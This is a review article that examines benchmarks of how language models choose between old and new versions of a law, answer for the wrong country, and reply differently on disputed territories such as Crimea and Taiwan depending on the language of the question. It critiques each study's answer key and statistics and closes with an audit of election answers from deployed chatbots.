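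The test has other limits. It relies on the cutoffs that the companies state, which may not match what the models learned. A final check of 37 of the main questions found no errors in the answer key, but the sample is so small that as many as 9.5% of the answers could still be wrong. Outsiders can't simply repeat the test, because Nicolaysen withholds the questions to keep them out of training data. Nicolaysen also founded the company that offers evaluations on them. The choice between Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, made almost no difference overall.

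### Old disputes under a new code

Nicolaysen's questions state the date that matters. People with a legal problem usually tell a story with several dates, and the model has to work out which one decides the applicable law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* introduces TALD-Bench (short for "temporal applicable-law determination") to test this on Chinese civil cases. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate laws on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and several other subjects, but the old laws still govern many disputes over earlier events.

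The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old laws and half under the Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the legal provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of provisions that the court cited. The score is the number of provisions for which model and court chose the same version, divided by the number that either of them chose. If yᵢ is the court's version of provision i, ŷᵢ is the model's, and −1 means "not chosen", then:

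TALD = |{i : ŷᵢ = yᵢ ≠ −1}| ÷ |{i : yᵢ ≠ −1 or ŷᵢ ≠ −1}|

For example, suppose the court applied the old rules on breach of contract and on damages, and the model cites the old rule on breach, the Code's rule on damages and the Code's rule on deposits. The model and the court agree on one provision out of three, so the score is 1/3. Without the irrelevant rule on deposits, the score would be 1/2. So a low score can come from citing the wrong rules as well as the wrong versions, but comparing the two halves of the test helps to distinguish these errors.

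Each run used 100 random cases from each half, and the researchers averaged four runs. The table shows the nine main models, generally at their highest reasoning setting. The last column shows the results when the instructions also included a short hint about time.

| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
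| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Without the hint, every model scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the old laws did. Depending on the model, 69–94% of errors came from citing the Code where an old law governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake.

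The models did much better when the researchers tested their legal knowledge separately. In 50 questions, the models received the text of a provision and had to identify whether it came from the Code or an earlier law. For instance, a provision that let only the descendants of a dead person's child inherit in the child's place came from an earlier law, because the Code extends this right to the children of the dead person's siblings. The models got 88–100% of these questions right. In another 16 questions, they had to identify which law applies under a stated condition. For example, the Code applies when the parties signed a contract before 2021 but the dispute is about performance afterwards. All nine models scored above 80% on these questions.

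These knowledge tests are easier than the cases. They offer two options, so guessing earns 50%, and 16 questions are too few to distinguish good knowledge from excellent knowledge. They also require only recognising a provision, which is easier than recalling its article number from a repealed law, as the cases require. A model could therefore pass the knowledge tests and fail the cases only because it couldn't recall the old numbering.

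### Hints and reasoning effort

The effect of the hint suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem. The hint was to pay attention to when events happened, the law's temporal effect and retroactivity. It didn't specify which law to prefer or include any provisions. With it, Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 0.135 to 0.474 and Qwen3-80B from 0.028 to 0.386, so these models must already have been able to produce the old article numbers.

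A stronger hint added a summary of the doctrine, including the exceptions that let the Code apply to earlier events. It raised Qwen3-80B's score further, to 0.512, but did not further improve Qwen3-235B's. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.156. So a reminder helps many models a good deal, but none gets close to its score on new-law cases.

The hint experiments lack an important control because they used only old-law cases. A hint about retroactivity might lead a model to cite old law more often in every case, including those that the Code governs. This would raise the reported scores without improving the model's judgment. A lawyer deciding whether to put such a hint in a prompt would need to know how it affects both kinds of case.

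More reasoning had mixed results. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at all four settings, and Gemini-3.1-Pro also hardly changed. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 0.292, the best of any main model without a hint, while the version that reasons first scored 0.020. The hints raised the reasoning version to 0.395 and lowered the direct one to 0.164.

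Similarly, without hints, models' ranks on three well-known tests of general ability, covering science, academic questions and programming, correlated only weakly with their ranks on old-law cases (0.15–0.19). With the strong hint, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. These figures come from only 10 to 13 model settings, so their exact values mean little, but the increase is consistent with the researchers' explanation. They propose that a model settles on the newer law so early that it never reasons about which version to apply.

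They looked for traces of this in four models by measuring entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words) at points where the model's reasoning mentioned a law or an effective date. Hints raised the entropy in all four. In Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised it from 0.315 to 0.462, while the score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. The increase in entropy could mean that the hint made the model reconsider which law applies, but it could also mean that the hint just made the model hesitate, and in Qwen3-235B the strong hint produced more entropy than the weak one with no gain in score.

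The researchers also tested some newer models without hints. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases, far above Opus 4.6, and between 0.67 and 0.72 on new-law cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at medium effort, its score rose from 0.124 to 0.410 on old law but fell from 0.788 to 0.682 on new law. This is a net improvement, but it also shows that the worry about the hints is realistic, because a model can improve on old law while getting worse on new law. Companies have since released newer models, and the gap may have narrowed further.

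### Courts' citations as an answer key

A court's choice of law, like an umpire's call in baseball, settles the matter for the parties unless a higher court intervenes, so a model that advises them should predict it. The court's citation is good but fallible evidence of what the law requires. Judges sometimes apply the wrong version, and they may leave out a provision that nobody disputed, in which case a model that names it loses marks. In some cases both versions are defensible, because lawyers can disagree about whether an exception lets the Code apply retroactively.

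The quality checks did not address these problems. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments to see whether the program had extracted the facts and citations accurately, but that check would not detect a court's mistake. The facts also come from the judgment, where the judge has already picked out the relevant events. A client's account would be messier, so real conversations may be harder than the test.

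None of this could easily produce a drop from about 0.8 to about 0.1. Random errors by courts would lower the scores in both halves. Court errors could explain the gap only if courts had wrongly cited old laws in most of the old-law cases, which is hard to believe. The answer key is therefore reliable enough to show that the models favour newer law. It is less suited to measuring how often they mislead people, partly because the researchers deliberately made the two halves equal in size. Old-law cases will become rarer as the events of 2020 recede.

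The score also doesn't measure whether a wrong version would have changed the outcome. The Code kept much of the old laws' content, so a model can cite an old law by mistake and still reach the right result. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured this for Thai law by giving 13 open models the correct sections in either the historical or the current wording. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The text the court applied in 2014 did not include siblings, but a version from 2015 does, and a model that read the newer text awarded the sister the money. The current text lowered scores by 0.45 on a ten-point scale where an amendment had changed the rule itself, but did not lower them where only the wording had changed.

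Their answer key has a different weakness. It uses the version in force on the day of the decision, which a program can look up, but the version that governs a dispute often depends on when the events took place. Chinese courts' citations avoid this problem because the judges have already decided which version applies.

Most tests of legal AI can't detect version errors. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 tests and found that 10 give a date for every question and 9 identify the version of the statute. They say that none grades models on the version, but this overlooks the formula in TALD-Bench, one of the 53. Answer keys also go out of date. Two years after the same team built an earlier test on Thai law, 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the current text.

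### Effective dates, versions and status

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of dates and versions more directly, again for Chinese law. A program generated the questions from official data about when each version of a law took effect, and the researchers checked them by hand. One set asks when a given version took effect. Another gives a law and a date and asks which version was valid then. A third set, the status questions, gives a version and a date and asks whether that version was valid then. For example, the Arbitration Law was not yet valid on 25 July 1995, and on 2 March 1998 the valid version was the original one. Each set has 452 to 485 questions.

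The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five models that Li and colleagues tested both with and without extended reasoning:

| Model | Date of entry into force | Valid version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 → 80.6 | 60.0 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 90.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.8 → 85.8 | 59.5 → 60.6 | 64.2 → 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 → 85.4 | 45.6 → 57.7 | 60.8 → 90.8 |
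| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 → 59.0 | 40.0 → 37.4 | 49.2 → 78.9 |
| LegalOne-8B | 43.7 → 74.2 | 24.6 → 47.1 | 54.8 → 86.9 |

Built-in reasoning raised the status score of every model tested with and without it by at least 23 points. Scores for naming the version stayed roughly level for GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, and rose for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and LegalOne-8B, which had started lower. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, fits the pattern, with 92.9% on status and 47.6% on versions. Llama3.1-8B and DISC-LawLLM-7B have no built-in reasoning mode, and telling them to think step by step lowered their status scores.

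Written reasoning probably helps more with status questions because they supply the version and the date, so a model that remembers when the law took effect only has to compare two dates. These questions also have only two possible answers, so the scores without reasoning were not far above guessing. To name the valid version, the model must recall every amendment and its exact label, and longer reasoning won't supply a label it never learned well.

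The errors support this, since on average 85% of the wrong answers about versions named the right law with the wrong label. GPT-5.4 tended to leave the label out, which counts as naming the original version, and LegalOne-8B tended to add labels where none belonged. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer labels but wrongly added more, while LegalOne-8B did the opposite. The scoring is somewhat strict about missing labels, because people often use a law's name alone to mean the current version, though the instructions did explain the convention. Qwen3.5-9B's result is slightly too low because the model ran out of space before answering 58 of the 452 questions.

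LexKairos includes other tasks that help interpret TALD-Bench. GPT-5.4 chose the correct order for four events from a case 98.4% of the time, and it was nearly as good at counting the days between two events. Trouble reading a chronology is therefore unlikely to explain errors on old disputes. GPT-5.4 was less accurate at applying legal time limits to a case, such as deciding whether a right to cancel a contract had expired (59.4%, or 69.4% with reasoning). That task has only 180 questions, because legal experts had to verify each one.

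Reasoning helped models answer status questions but helped most models much less on old disputes, even though both involve comparing dates with versions of a rule. The comparison is explicit in a status question, whereas in TALD-Bench without the hint, the model has to infer that the age of the dispute matters.

### Newer law and outdated values

Models that favour newer law can still give outdated answers. Two changes in German law show how the same habit can lead a model to give an old rule after it has changed, or a new rule for a time before it applied. Until the end of 2024, tenants had to object to an eviction notice in writing with a handwritten signature, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. Police generally needed a judge's order for a blood test in drink-driving cases until 24 August 2017, when a new rule let them order one themselves.

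Suppose a model learned German law as it stood in mid-2024 and applies it to every question. If the question is about a tenant's objection emailed in February 2025, the model will apply an outdated rule and treat the objection as invalid. If it is about a driver stopped in March 2017, the model will apply a newer rule and answer that the police could order the blood test themselves. Whether the model's version of the law is too old or too new therefore depends on the date in the question.

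Both examples come from *Asking For An Old Friend*, for which Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions of these two kinds with a language model's help and had legal experts check them. Without access to documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for using the right version on 13.9% of the questions about amendments after its cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 5.2%. When an older version of a single provision governed, ChatGPT-5.2 did so on 34.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 15.0% and DeepSeek v3.2 on 12.4%. The two parts used different models, so the results don't show which error is more common. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a built-in preference for recent law as mixed, because models working from memory did only slightly better on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones.

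The Norwegian test showed little sign of such a preference. Opus 5.5 gave 57 outdated values and 49 later ones. The questions put the date next to the thing asked for, which may have worked much like the hint in TALD-Bench. The comparison is loose, since recalling a tax rate is a different task from choosing between two bodies of law.

Models can give an outdated answer when a question has no date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, took 8,746 changes of officeholder from Wikidata and asked four small open models who holds each post. All four assigned a higher probability to the former holder's name than to the successor's in slightly over half of the cases, often because the model had not learned the successor well. Among the cases where a model clearly could produce the newer name, it still favored the older one 4–10% of the time. Putting a date before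 the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts, but Hossain and colleagues had selected them because a dated question brought out the newer name. Adding a date would therefore correct a much smaller share of outdated answers in general.

This is probably because a model falls back on whichever version of a rule its training made strongest. China's Civil Code was a major reform, and people had been writing about it for years by the time developers trained the models in TALD-Bench. An obscure amendment gets far less attention, and documents about the old rule stay online. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that a third of the published legal answers it examined now cite at least one law that is no longer in force, and a model trained on such answers will learn the old law.

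Models can therefore keep giving outdated answers even when a rule changed well before their training cutoff. *BanglaShield* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 cited Bangladesh's Digital Security Act 2018 when asked for help getting around the law on home security cameras. Bangladesh had repealed that act in 2023, about two years before the model's stated cutoff of July 2025. None of these studies counted how often each version of a rule appears in the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. TALD-Bench covers only one famous reform, so its results can't show whether models tend to give newer law in general or only newer law that people have written a lot about.

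## Experiments on whose answer models give across countries and languages

The minimum age for voting in national elections is 16 in Austria and 18 in Germany, so the question "What is the voting age?", asked in German, has no single right answer unless it names the country. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) call such questions region-conditional in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries, and used GPT-5.5 to sort them by the kind of knowledge they test.

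Region-conditional questions cover matters such as speed limits, prescription policies and civil procedure. Region-independent questions, such as those in mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. Other questions concern a particular place but have one fixed answer. Some of these cover widely documented subjects, such as a major war, and others cover subjects known mainly from local sources, such as a folk instrument.

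GPT-5.5 also translated every question into English, which shows how removing the local language affects accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language and then in English. The last column shows how much more accuracy fell after translation on region-conditional questions than on region-independent ones.

| Model | Region-independent | Region-conditional | Extra loss (points) |
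|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 → 76.0 | 75.9 → 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 → 75.5 | 77.7 → 69.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 → 76.0 | 76.2 → 71.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 → 73.2 | 64.8 → 64.4 | 1.5 |

The open models in the main results usually did better in English, but English helped every one of them less on region-conditional questions than on region-independent ones. English was therefore less favorable on region-conditional questions for all 23 models, though the difference was small for most of the commercial ones.

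One possible explanation is that translation removes a clue to the country. A question about tenancy suggests Brazil or Portugal when it is in Portuguese, but the United States or Britain when it is in English. Many of the new errors would then be wrong-authority answers. However, the instructions named the country in both versions, so this explanation works only if models partly ignore that information.

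Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Mathematical terms have standard English equivalents, but the name of a court procedure or a type of lease may have none, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations. The results on local knowledge questions give this explanation some support. Each of these questions has one fixed answer, which models can't confuse with another country's rule, yet translation lowered Gemini's score by 11.9 points, GPT-5.5's by 9.1 and Claude's by 6.2. Models may also recall a fact more easily in the language of the documents they learned it from, which would affect questions about local law as well as local music.

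To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have professional translators redo a sample of the legal questions, then ask each one with and without the country's name. If the lost clue is the cause, naming the country should improve accuracy more on the English versions than on the originals. Including another country's correct answer among the options would also help, because a wrong choice currently doesn't usually show which country's rule the model applied.

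When places share a language, models can also answer for the wrong one. Across all region-specific questions, models were on average 3.6 points more accurate in Chinese than in English on those from mainland China, but 1.2 points less accurate on those from Hong Kong. This would be expected if models treated Chinese as a sign of the mainland, although the two sets of questions come from different exams and may differ in other ways.

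### Language as a clue to the country

Wang and Suresh (2026) provide more direct evidence for questions that name no country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, they gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers described.

When instructed to give a single answer, models described American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English topics and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese topics. All seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese companies, showed the same pattern. Without that instruction, models more often answered the English topics in general terms or compared several countries.

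The topics are bare phrases, and people usually give a chatbot more context, so the percentages may not carry over to real conversations. The direction of the results is more reliable because it appears in models from both countries. It also makes the lost-clue explanation for the exam results somewhat more plausible, although the models that took the exams had been told the country, unlike the models here.

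### The same problem in three cities

A model can answer incorrectly even when the question names the place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, removed local terms, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024. Each model had to cite and summarise a legal provision that applied. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

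| Place | Any error | Serious error | Any error, leaving out "no law" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column is needed because a model could reply that no written law applied. Curran and colleagues included those replies in the total but did not count them as errors. Gemini gave 75 of the 86. Leaving out all 86 raises every error rate but does not change the order of the cities.

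"Any error" includes some trivial ones. When asked how long a Los Angeles landlord may hold a former tenant's deposit, one model correctly answered 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Older versions of the code had the rule at (g)(1), so the citation was probably outdated, not invented. Serious errors are better evidence of a gap in knowledge, and they were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

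The error rate in the Sydney answers also differs by level of government. Models cited the Residential Tenancies Act, a New South Wales state law, 32 times and made some mistake every time. They cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, 33 times and made mistakes in 39% of those answers. Curran and colleagues suggest that people write less about the law of smaller jurisdictions, so models have less to learn from. New South Wales has about 8 million people, compared with about 39 million in California.

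The models may also have done well on Los Angeles partly because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which leaves fewer titles to get wrong. They cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney. This does not explain why they did worse on Sydney than on London.

Companies have since replaced all three models, so the rates are out of date. The study also doesn't show where the wrong summaries came from. A false statement about Sydney tenancies could be English law labelled as Australian, or match no law anywhere.

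Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, come closer to testing for such mix-ups. They wrote sets of facts that mention no legal system and asked newer models how the laws of China, California and Germany would treat them. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may be valid only if a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, a legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it later.

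In one task, the model chooses among ready-made combinations of three conclusions. In a harder task, it must match each conclusion to its legal system. Yang and colleagues report that models often chose the correct combination but still failed at the matching, perhaps because the options in the first task let them eliminate implausible combinations. A model can therefore identify the correct rules but attach them to the wrong countries. The test may understate the problem, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on its answer and cited the right sources. This will have removed many questions that models find hard.

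### Disputed territories in 49 languages

Unlike a question about the voting age, a question about who owns a disputed territory isn't settled by naming the place. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built BorderLines, the first large test of how models answer such questions. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote multiple-choice questions such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?" They asked each question in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all.

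The answer key names the country that controls the territory, according to Wikipedia. For 90 territories the list gave no single controller, so the researchers measured only whether a model's answers agreed with one another. For the rest, they compared how often a model named the controller in the controller's own language (C) with how often it did so in the other claimants' languages (N):

bias = (C − N) ÷ N

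The tested version of GPT-4 named the controller 76.9% of the time in the controller's language and 63.2% of the time in the other languages, a relative bias of about 22%. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper reduced the bias to 10%, while telling it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language was being used raised it to 34%.

These averages conceal some odd results. The table shows GPT-4's answers on three of the best-known disputes. (Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses simplified ones.)

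| Territory | Plain question | As a UN peacekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia, in Russian; Ukraine, in Ukrainian | Ukraine, in both languages |
| Golan Heights | Israel, in both Hebrew and Arabic | Israel, in Hebrew; Syria, in Arabic |
| Taiwan | Republic of China, in both scripts | People's Republic of China, in simplified characters; Republic of China, in traditional ones |

The peacekeeper instruction removed the disagreement about Crimea but created new disagreements about the Golan Heights and Taiwan. It also made GPT-4 less consistent about territories with no single controller. The varied effect is unsurprising, because an instruction to be neutral doesn't specify which facts to report.

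"Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could be a question about control or about legal title, because Russia has governed Crimea since 2014 but most governments regard it as part of Ukraine. GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian, adding that Ukraine has international recognition, and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, adding that the annexation was illegal. The full answers were therefore closer to each other than the choices the researchers scored.

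Part of the measured bias may also come from weaker language skills. A model that understands Tagalog less well than Chinese will make more mistakes in Tagalog about any territory, disputed or not. Li and colleagues also used machine translation, which they found unreliable for some less common languages. Questions about undisputed territories would have shown how much of the gap comes from language problems, much as the region-independent questions do in INCLUDE-2.0.

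*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) applies BorderLines to models that receive articles from state media. It also describes an earlier experiment in which Wikipedia pages in several languages made answers the most consistent, while pages in a single language increased the bias. This fits the idea that a model's answer depends on whose documents it draws on, whether from training or from a search.

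### Asking a model to take a side

The language of a question and the country where a company trained the model can favor different answers. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate these two effects using GPT-4 and four small models, one each from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States.

The researchers first asked models 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its international dialling code, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. A language model has no country, so its answer shows which one it associates with the question. Human raters found that the American model, Llama 3 8B, gave China's answer to 53% of the questions in Chinese and America's to 16%. The Chinese model, Qwen1.5 7B, gave America's answer to 56% of the questions in English and China's to 9%. In almost every combination of model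 and language, the language of the question affected the answer more than the model's country of origin did. GPT-4 often replied that it had no country.

Kim and Kim then asked about four disputes. Two are about islands that two countries claim, one is about whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history, and one is about Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean women. The last is about past conduct more than official status. They conclude that a model's origin affects its answers more on disputes than on plain facts.

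The Korean model's answers support this conclusion. In disputes that involved Korea, 31 of its 48 answers favored Korea and 6 favored the other side. But only 14 of the Chinese model's 32 answers favored China, while 11 favored the opposing side, and none of its English answers favored China. Four disputes and a few small models are too few to establish a general rule.

The format of the question had a clearer effect. When Kim and Kim asked the Korean model for its view in its own words, they classed 12 of 16 answers as "invalid", a label they applied to balanced answers as well as refusals and irrelevant replies. When they asked it to choose a country, to judge a statement true or false, or to decide as a historian, they classed only 2 of 48 answers as invalid. Much of the partisanship therefore appeared because they had asked the model to take a side.

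Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked newer and larger models about more subjects. They tested nine models on 24 political issues, wording each question in three ways and taking the majority answer. Seven of the issues involve countries with different languages, and they tested seven of the models on these in both languages. The models reversed their position between languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

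Changing the language altered these seven models' original English positions 30 times. Arguing for the opposite side altered them 27 times, even though the researchers tried that on more issues. The comparison isn't quite fair, since an issue tested in two other languages gave a model two chances to change. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers vary more between attempts, and they did not report how often a position would have changed if they had just repeated the question.

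Answers about Crimea were more stable than GPT-4's had been in 2023. Six of the seven models answered "Ukraine" to at least two of the three wordings of the ownership question in every condition. The models may have improved, or "Who owns Crimea?" may refer more clearly to legal title than the BorderLines question does.

Most of the questions on disputes ask which side is "justified" and list two countries to choose from, which invites the model to endorse a claim. A model that supports Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish is inconsistent, and could give people in the two countries opposite impressions of the same dispute. But the result doesn't show that the model would misreport either government's position if asked. Alali and colleagues found that o3-mini declined to take a side on Kashmir when asked directly but took one under each of the other prompting methods. They describe the model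 as neutral until the prompts changed its answer, whereas in a test of accurate reporting, the original answer might have been scored as fully correct.

### The Taiwan benchmark

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and traditional Chinese, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, the official name of the state that governs Taiwan. It must also not be evasive or use any of a list of phrases that Ko associates with Beijing, including "province of China" and "One China principle".

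Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models show language bias, which the paper defines as different scores in the two languages or different results on individual questions. The paper's own results don't support that number:

| Difference between Chinese and English scores | Models |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.2, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Max, DeepSeek R1 |
| One question | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, MiniMax M2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Kimi K2.5 |
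| Two questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o |
| Four questions | DeepSeek Chat |

The five models in the top row also had the same result in both languages on every question, so at most 12 models show a difference. Ko seems to have reached 15 by subtracting the two models with perfect scores. That treats any failed answer as a sign of language bias, even though Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten questions in both languages.

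Even 12 may be too high, because Ko asked each question only once per language, and a second attempt might have erased a difference of one question. Ko reports a statistically significant difference only for DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round (p = 0.046). The formula used to calculate that p-value is unreliable for so few cases. If language made no difference, the chance of all four disagreements going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With ten questions, a model would need at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, for the exact version of the test to show a significant difference.

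Ko also suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread Beijing's position among English speakers, since some of the models scored worse in English. Ko calls this speculative, and the evidence is thin. DeepSeek Chat did much worse in English, but Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each did worse by only one question, MiniMax M2 did better by one, and the other two Chinese models failed every question.

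The difference between models from different countries is much larger. The ten American models each passed between five and ten questions in each language, and the six Chinese models between none and six. Chinese rules on what models may say are a likely reason. The result depends on what counts as a pass, but not on one or two answers.

### An answer key has to follow somebody

Suppose a model replies, "Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China. The government in Taipei, which controls the island, rejects this." Both sentences are true, and neither endorses Beijing's claim, but the reply would fail under Ko's rules because it contains a forbidden phrase. A real example appears in Ko's discussion of failed answers by American models, which more often used wording like "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China" when answering in Chinese. Ko takes this as a sign of contaminated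 training data, but the wording may simply describe Beijing's position without endorsing it.

If a member of China's legislature wrote a similar test with the opposite answer key, Qwen3 Max might score well and GPT-5.2 might fail. Both tests would measure agreement with a government. A ministry in Taipei may reasonably use such a test to choose a chatbot that follows the official line, but presenting the score as a measure of accuracy would be misleading.

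The answer key in BorderLines is less partisan, but it also involves a choice between control and legal title. Control is usually easier to check, and the researchers acknowledge that the disputes have no ground truth, so they call their measure "concurrence" instead of accuracy. But a model that names Ukraine as the owner of Crimea because most governments do would score lower wherever the key goes by control.

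Romanou and colleagues warn of the same risk in their own exam questions, some of which deal with disputed events. They note that scoring against one fixed option can "present a single authority's view as fact". School examiners in one country may require an answer that examiners in a neighboring country would mark wrong.

Measuring consistency across languages requires no answer key, but it doesn't avoid the problem. A model can be perfectly consistent by repeating one government's position in every language, as Qwen3 Max did. It can also score lower for emphasising control in one language and recognition in another, even when everything it says is true.

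### Scoring each authority's position

A fairer test would ask what each authority has declared and check the answers against its own documents. Like Beverley and Limbaugh's database, it would keep the claims separate from the question of who is right. For Crimea, part of the answer key could look like this:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Who has governed Crimea since 2014? | Russia |
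| What is Russia's official position? | Crimea has been part of Russia since March 2014 |
| What is Ukraine's official position? | Crimea is Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation |
| What did the UN General Assembly say in March 2014? | It affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and called on states not to recognise a change in Crimea's status |

An experimenter would put all four questions to a model in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The errors would be easy to classify. An answer that Russia accepts Crimea as Ukrainian is outdated, since Russia did so before 2014, and an answer that the General Assembly approved the annexation is invented. If errors are more common in one language, the experimenter has found a language effect that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the dispute.

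Questions about the claimants' own positions may be too easy, because a model can guess that each government claims the territory for itself. Other countries' positions are harder to guess, particularly when they have changed. The test could ask which Chinese government Honduras recognised in January 2023 and which it recognised in April, after its switch to Beijing, or whether the United States recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights before March 2019. It could also adapt the matching task in CrossLex by giving the model a list of governments and a list of positions to pair.

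The answer key would have to follow the wording of official documents closely. In a joint statement that took effect in 1979, the United States said it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. A key that said "accepts" instead would mark a correct answer wrong.

People also ask broad questions such as "Is Taiwan a country?", and a model that can report every government's position may still give a one-sided reply. The scorer could therefore check whether the reply attributes the position it gives and reports it correctly. *WildSEEK* (2026) has a comparable rule for undisputed matters. When a user's country is unknown, an answer scores zero if it relies on American institutions or laws without identifying them as American. On the same principle, a model would lose marks for presenting either "Taiwan is a province of China" or "Taiwan is a sovereign state" as settled.

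Some people would object that this treats unequal claims as equal. A government that runs a territory, holds elections there and issues its passports has more support for its claim than one that has never governed it. The test can partly meet this objection by requiring those facts too, so an answer that doesn't say who governs Taiwan would be incomplete. It can't satisfy someone who thinks such facts settle statehood, as a declaratory theorist might, because the scorer still wouldn't treat "yes" as the only correct answer.

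Whoever writes the key also has to decide which authorities to include. A list of only the two claimants would leave out international courts and most of the world's governments, while a list of every state would be too long to score. A practical rule would be to include the claimants, whoever is in control, any relevant UN body or international court, and the government of the place where the user lives. This still involves judgement, but critics can see the choice and rerun the scores with a different list.

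## What deployed chatbots have told users

Experimenters usually put a fixed question to a fixed model, but someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone is using a larger product. The company adds hidden instructions to the model, along with software that decides how to handle each question, including whether to search the web, a decision engineers call routing. Auditors test the whole product by asking questions that users might ask and checking the replies against official sources, so their results are closer to what people read. But they can rarely see which part of the product caused an error, and the company can change any part at any time without announcing it.

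The States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on elections, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and to the AI summaries in Google's search results in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in the first round, and none in the second. However, around 2 February, partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. Its summaries had averaged about 225 words, and the new replies had nine. A list of links contains hardly any claims that could be wrong, so Google's perfect score may partly reflect this change. ChatGPT's results are better evidence of improved accuracy, although the second round covered three states instead of six.

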